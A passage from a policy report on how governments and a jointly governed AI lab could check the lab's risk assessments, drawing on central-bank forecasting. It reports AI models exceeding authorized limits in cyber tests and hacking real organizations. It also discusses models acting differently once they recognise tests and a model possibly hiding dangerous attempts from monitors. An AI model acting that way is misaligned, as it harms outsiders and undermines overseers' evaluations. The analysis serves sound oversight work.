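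METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to the description of the tool improvements. Neither correction affected the rating. But the first matters a good deal to readers who trusted the original sentence about the survey, and nobody could have made it from the published report alone.

The review also came late. METR (2026) published it on May 8, and it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. The terms of access have improved since then:

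| METR review | What METR could see | What Anthropic could block | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated research | Selected internal documents, with a chance to discuss them with staff | Any passage, or the whole review | Risk very low, but evidence inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | Only the internal version of the August report | Any passage, or the whole review | Published without redactions |
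| November 2026, automated research | A private version of the August report and extensive internal data | Non-public information | Risk low, but a warning threshold possibly crossed |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) described the October review as relatively lightweight. Five days before it appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It preferred to show the material to evaluators who would publish their conclusions.

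The wider access produced a more useful disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. An official who looked only at the risk ratings would miss this disagreement, which is worth asking about because an early warning is meant to come while the risk is still low.

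Reviewers who need a company's cooperation also have reasons to avoid offending it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. Each company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR admitted that its need for good relationships affected which redactions it contested, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, but it stood by its conclusions. A reviewer with a legal right of access would have less need for such compromises.

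### What government officials have been able to see

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can test models directly instead of only reading reports about them. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access enabled and some of the usual safeguards disabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. AISI published its findings on August 4, and Anthropic followed with its own investigation in October.

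That is a strong argument for government testing, even though AISI's own setup let the model reach outsiders. But AISI depended on Anthropic for access. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had, for the first time, left AISI out of testing a model before its release.

Members of the US Congress have had less success. Individual members can ask for records but cannot subpoena them. In August, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked Anthropic for the logs of three incidents in which its models had hacked real companies. Anthropic replied two weeks later, but in a second letter the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. One unanswered question was how often in the past year a model in use inside Anthropic had acted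 outside its authorized limits.

Anthropic initially missed a cybersecurity incident in its own records. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts that staff came across while collecting material for METR, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million and used Claude to review those. It found no other cases as serious.

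So the outsiders' request led to a discovery before they had read anything. It seems unlikely that any government could repeat a search of that size without the company's computers and, probably, its models.

### A separate reading of Anthropic's cryptography results

In November 2026, officials got a much better second opinion on a mathematical question. Anthropic had found a new attack on some of the problems behind post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to protect data even from future quantum computers. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on the difficulty of finding secrets hidden in structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in very many dimensions.

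Anthropic gave the results to several cryptographers on November 16 and published them on November 30. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 experts, released CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The next day, the security firm Trail of Bits published *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, by Ryan (2026). Both assessments found that the attack did not break lattice-based cryptography.

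The panel had to work out whether an attack that looked alarming in theory could do any damage. Roughly, the number of steps it needs is:

*steps = n^(c × log n)*

Here *n* is the size of each structured block in the lattice, and *c* depends on the number of blocks and the details of the attack. As *n* grows, the number of steps increases much more slowly than cryptographers had expected for such problems. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* fixed at 256 and become more secure by adding blocks. With logarithms to base 2, a *c* of 1 would then mean 2^64 steps, which is within reach of large computer networks today, while a *c* of 20 would mean 2^1280, which is infeasible. An official cannot tell from the theorem alone which of these is closer to the truth.

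The panel estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks needed vastly less computation and were already impractical. The estimate agreed with Anthropic's view that the results had no practical consequences for current systems. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

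The panel expected the attack to improve soon and urged standards bodies to approve alternatives based on different mathematics. It also asked AI labs to disclose which systems had resisted their attacks and how hard they had tried to break them. On December 3 the US standards agency, NIST (2026), announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It told organizations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

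### Why a model's behavior is harder to check

Anthropic had published its proofs, and a computer had checked them, so nobody had to trust the company that the theorems were true. The standards were also public, so cryptographers could estimate how difficult an attack would be without seeing anything else inside Anthropic. Many people had also spent their careers attacking systems like these, and most of them worked outside AI companies.

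A risk assessment of a model's behavior is harder for outsiders to check than a mathematical proof. The evidence is in private logs and training records, and no proof checker can confirm that a model will behave well next month. Testing can also change the evidence, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema examined Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the automated audits, reviewers with access to the model's internal workings found signs that it had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 percent. cheema objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

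The effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 43 percent of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 0.57 percent of all tests, a little over half the true rate. If it recognizes 99 percent, they will see it misbehave in 0.01 percent and may conclude that it is a hundred times safer than it is. Independent testers would be misled in the same way unless their tests were harder to recognize.

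Cryptographic work is easy to check only when it is public. In the same week, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about other discoveries, which affected some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at both companies had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and would not publish their methods.

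Secrecy is sensible here, since publication could help attackers. The US government can still form its own view because the National Security Agency employs expert codebreakers. A government without such an agency has to rely on what US officials and the two companies choose to tell it.

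## What the central bank record implies for a jointly governed AI lab

Governments that jointly own an AI lab could give themselves the right to read its records, instead of having to ask a company for permission. But their representatives on the lab's governing body would still rely on a risk assessment by the lab's own staff when deciding whether a new model was safe enough to release. FOMC members rely on the Tealbook in a similar way, but the Tealbook is far easier to check.

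Europe may soon have a jointly governed AI lab. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland are working with the European Commission to create a research lab from public computing capacity and private investment, according to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), a statement from the French president's office. *Intelligence artificielle* (Libnanews, 2026) describes the lab, the European Future AI Initiative, as a non-profit with €800 million in private commitments over five years. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that leaders of 21 countries and the Commission had also called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body.

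### Who would advise the governments

Early proposals for joint labs included little about technical advice. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single lab with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. The lab would stop building if it could not prove its models safe, but the proposal did not include a governing board to judge the proof. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposed that mid-sized powers pool their computers and researchers. Member states would oversee the lab and its appointed leaders would run it, but the blueprint did not explain how the member states would get technical advice.

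*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest answer. A board of political representatives, one from each country, would appoint the lab's director and approve major decisions about scaling up and releasing models. Two boards of independent experts would report directly to the political board, one to audit the lab and the other to advise on scaling and release. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that independent advice prevents "overreliance on internal staff", provided the experts can see enough of the lab's work.

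The expert boards also have weaknesses. The one that advises on releases would help the lab's leaders write the safety framework and then audit how they applied it, so it would partly be checking its own work. Members of the other board would propose their own successors for the political board to approve, and this could keep one school of thought in place for years.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project based on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Deploying a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The proposal suggests nine founders, so any four could block a deployment. But it gives the governors no standing technical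 adviser, and private companies would develop the models under contract. A founder such as New Zealand could help block a deployment, but would have to get its technical advice at home or from the company that built the model.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a project run by the US government alone. She would put technical experts on the board itself, with legal power to stop the work. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe before each major step, such as training a model or deploying it inside the project. She cites a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which distinguished describing a risk from deciding what to do about it, because the decision involves value judgments. Svensson divided a central bank's work in almost the same way.

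However, Hastings-Woodhouse would also let her expert board decide how much risk is acceptable. Christina Romer's argument about inflation and output applies here. How much danger to accept in return for a useful model is not a technical question, so political members have a better claim than experts to decide it.

Seating scientists beside the politicians is a cheaper way to get expertise onto the board. Each member state of CERN, the European physics laboratory, appoints one scientific and one political delegate to its governing body, according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*. The Centre for Future Generations also recommends a mix of technical and political members for Europe's planned lab. A scientific delegate could recognize a poor answer from the staff, but could rarely show what was wrong with it without analysts or access to the lab's data.

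These designs draw on CERN, Intelsat and nuclear regulation. Applying the central bank record to them goes beyond what their authors argue. The inferences and invented figures in the rest of this comparison are this report's own, except where a name is attached.

### How far the comparison holds

| | Federal Reserve staff forecast | AI lab risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| When outcomes test it | Every quarter | Perhaps never, for the worst outcomes |
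| Evidence | Mostly public statistics | Mostly private logs, tests and training records |
| Outside competitors | Many private forecasters | A few evaluators, who need access |
| What the authors judge | An economy they did not build | A model they or their colleagues built |
| Plans it depends on | A path for interest rates | Training, safeguards and release |
| If it is badly wrong | The committee can change the rate later | The damage may be irreversible |

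The case for deferring to Federal Reserve staff rested on measurements of how accurate their forecasts were. The Romers could compare the staff with private forecasters and with the committee because all three predicted the same published numbers. Lab staff know more about their model than political members do, but nobody has measured how well they judge the danger it poses.

They also have more reason to be optimistic than an economist forecasting inflation, because a high estimate of risk may delay something their colleagues have spent a year building. Making the lab a non-profit removes the shareholders, but the governments that paid for it will want results, so the political members may themselves apply pressure. The Federal Reserve's forecasts in the 1970s were too low partly because people at the Board supplied unrealistic figures for money growth. A lab's leaders could influence a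 risk assessment in the same way, by supplying hopeful assumptions about safeguards rather than changing the conclusion directly.

Builders can also change the model they are testing, whereas economists cannot train the economy to match their forecast. If a model fails a safety test, the lab can train it until it passes, but the training may remove the problem or only its symptoms.

The Federal Reserve staff's inside knowledge of future interest rates was of no use to the committee, which set those rates itself. But a lab's staff draw up most of the plans for training and release, so political members need to learn those plans from them. Outside evaluators need to know the plans too. If they disagree with the staff about a model, the reason may be that only the staff know about a safeguard the lab will add next month.

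A risk assessment also depends on the release plan it assumes, much as a Tealbook forecast depends on its assumed path for interest rates. Suppose the staff put the yearly risk of serious harm at 1 percent if only 500 vetted companies can use a model, and at 4 percent if anyone can. An assessment that gives only the first number becomes misleading once the lab opens access to everyone. Political members should ask for an estimate under each release plan they might approve, just as Svensson wanted forecasts for alternative interest-rate paths.

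The lab's board needs more than the mean forecast, which is all the committee needs in his simplest version of deference. Releasing a model can change the chance of an extreme outcome while hardly affecting the average outcome, and the board most needs to know about the extreme one.

### Ten years without an accident

The obvious way to judge a lab's assessments is to see whether anything terrible happens. If the yearly risk is constant and each year is independent of the others, then:

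*chance of no accident in n years = (1 − yearly risk)ⁿ*

The chance of ten years without an accident is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90, if the yearly risk is 1 percent, and 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, if it is 5 percent. Ten years without an accident are therefore only one and a half times as likely at the lower risk. A political member who initially thought the two risks equally likely should be about 60 percent confident in the lower one after those ten years. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the lower risk would take 73 years without an accident.

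At 95 percent confidence, ten clean years rule out only yearly risks above about 26 percent. Even this overstates what the record can show, because the lab will have replaced its models many times, and the early years are weak evidence about the latest one.

Combining the records of several labs would help if their risks were similar and independent. The probability that ten labs would all have ten clean years is 0.37 at a yearly risk of 1 percent and 0.006 at 5 percent, so such a record would clearly distinguish the two levels of risk. But labs copy one another's methods and safeguards, so they may share an undiscovered fault.

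Scoring forecasters on accidents alone can also reward the wrong one. Suppose the score is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, with an accident counted as 1 and a clean year as 0. In a clean year, a forecaster who predicted 1 percent has a squared error of 0.0001, and one who predicted 5 percent has 0.0025. The complacent forecaster looks better in every clean year, even if the true annual risk is 5 percent. At that risk, a decade has about a 60 percent chance of passing without an accident, which would lead the board to trust the forecaster who understated the risk.

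### Predictions that can be scored

Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody has an established method for forecasting AI catastrophes, but she expects estimates of the risk from the next stage of development to be more accurate than long-range ones. A lab could go further and have its staff predict things that the board can check within weeks or months:

- The next model's score on a particular capability test, predicted before training ends.
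- The number of incidents next quarter in which a model exceeds its permissions.
- The share of deliberately planted misbehavior that the lab's monitoring will catch.
- The hours that outside testers will need to get past a new safeguard.

A board can tell good forecasters from bad ones much sooner by checking their predictions of frequent events than their predictions of rare accidents. Suppose the lab's staff expect four incidents a quarter, a rival team expects eight, and 30 occur in the first year. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, that total is about 120 times as likely under the rival team's forecast as under the staff's.

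But incident counts are easy to distort, because a lab that searches less will find fewer incidents. Anthropic, for example, found one of its own only while collecting material for METR. The board would need to fix the definition and the search method in advance, and have someone other than the forecasters count the incidents. Capability tests stop being informative once models reach the top score, so the staff would have to keep replacing them.

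The harder question is whether people who predict small incidents well can also judge catastrophes. US nuclear regulation raises the same difficulty. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that reactor designs must show an expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years, which no regulator can check by waiting. Engineers can estimate such a figure by combining the failure rates of individual parts. A lab could try something similar:

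*yearly risk ≈ harmful attempts per year × share that monitoring misses × share of missed attempts that end in catastrophe*

If a model makes ten attempts a year, 10 percent are missed, and each missed attempt has a 1 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 1 percent. The board could score the staff on the first two numbers. But if the chance of catastrophe is really 5 percent per missed attempt, the yearly risk is about 5 percent, and the board couldn't tell from those scores. A capable model might also hide its most dangerous attempts best, so that they are missed more often than average.

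Scoring therefore works better for detecting bad forecasters than for certifying good ones. Staff who cannot predict next quarter's incidents give others little reason to trust their forecasts of catastrophes. But even staff who predict incidents well may fail when conditions change, as the Federal Reserve's staff did in 2021.

### Arrangements worth copying

The archive of dated forecasts is the easiest arrangement to copy and probably the most valuable. Without the Greenbooks, nobody could have discovered that the staff had once beaten private forecasters or that their lead later shrank. Before each test or release, a lab should deposit its predictions with a secretariat outside its management, along with the release plan those predictions assume. The Greenbooks' five-year publication delay would be far too long for models that are in use for only months, but the political members could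 see the forecast scores immediately even if the public could not.

The archive should also record when political members overrule the staff and what those members expected to happen. The Romers had too few committee forecasts to settle some of their questions. If a lab recorded 50 predictions for each model, from both the staff and those who doubt them, it could learn within a few years whose disagreements with the staff were worth taking seriously.

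Analysts who answer to the political members are more useful at a lab than at a central bank, because a lab's political members have no equivalent of the Blue Chip survey to read instead. The expert boards that Petropoulos and colleagues propose would meet part of this need. The Bank of England's experience suggests adding a few full-time analysts with access to unfinished work. Small countries could share a team. National testing institutes could lend the analysts for a few years, so their careers would not depend on the lab.

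Choosing the analysts would be difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. A distinguished research record is therefore not enough to show that a candidate knows the subject, and political members may not be able to tell which candidates do. Scored predictions would also help them choose.

A rival assessment is worth commissioning only if it uses different evidence. Averaging the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts with Blue Chip's improved them very little, because the two sets of forecasts had mostly the same errors. A second team that reread the lab's test results would probably add as little. The team should instead run tests that the lab has never seen and the model is unlikely to recognize, collect incident reports from users, and question people who have tried to misuse the model. Its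 estimates might be less accurate on average and still be useful, as households' inflation expectations were in 2021.

Named responsibility for forecasts would also suit a lab, but it would need to be divided by role. Nobody in particular was answerable for the Bank of England's collective forecast. At a lab, the head of the risk team could sign the estimate, the director could sign the recommendation to release, and each political member could record a vote with reasons. That would keep members from presenting a decision to accept a known risk as a technical finding. Where secrecy is necessary, the names and reasons can stay within the governing body. Signing their names can also make people cautious. Scoring their predictions for accuracy would discourage this when predictions are frequent, but would do little for predictions about catastrophes.

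### The case for deferring to the lab's staff

The central bank record also gives political members good reason for modesty. FOMC members were mostly well informed, and many had research departments, but they still made their inflation forecasts worse by departing from the staff's. Ministers' representatives would know far less about AI than FOMC members know about inflation. The lab's staff would have worked with the model for months and noticed things that are never written down in an assessment.

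Political members could also have worse motives than the staff. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that countries with influence over funding might favor projects that help their own industries. A government could find reasons to call a model safe if it wants early access for its companies, or dangerous if it fears losing jobs. Its analysts may end up writing arguments for a position it has already taken.

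Checking also takes time and exposes secrets to more people. If a less careful competitor is close behind, a long review could increase the danger. Forethought worries that an international project would be more bureaucratic and harder to secure than a national one, so it would limit the other members' influence to a few decisions and leave daily management to the United States. When METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research in May and November 2026, it disputed parts of the company's case but accepted its risk ratings both times.

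These are strong reasons to leave most technical questions to the staff, especially where their predictions have proved accurate, but weaker reasons to accept an untested assurance about catastrophe. The Romers could check the Federal Reserve staff's record, whereas a new lab's staff would start without one.

Political members can also scrutinize some staff conclusions less than others. Builders who warn that their own model is dangerous are speaking against their interest in releasing it, so a board can reasonably accept the warning with little argument and reserve its analysts for checking claims that a model is safe. Central banks have no close equivalent, because a forecast that is too high can do as much harm as one that is too low.

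But staff may hesitate to give a warning if they know that any warning will stop a release for months. Hastings-Woodhouse sensibly proposes letting anyone on the technical staff halt the work at once, and requiring approval from someone senior only for a longer pause.
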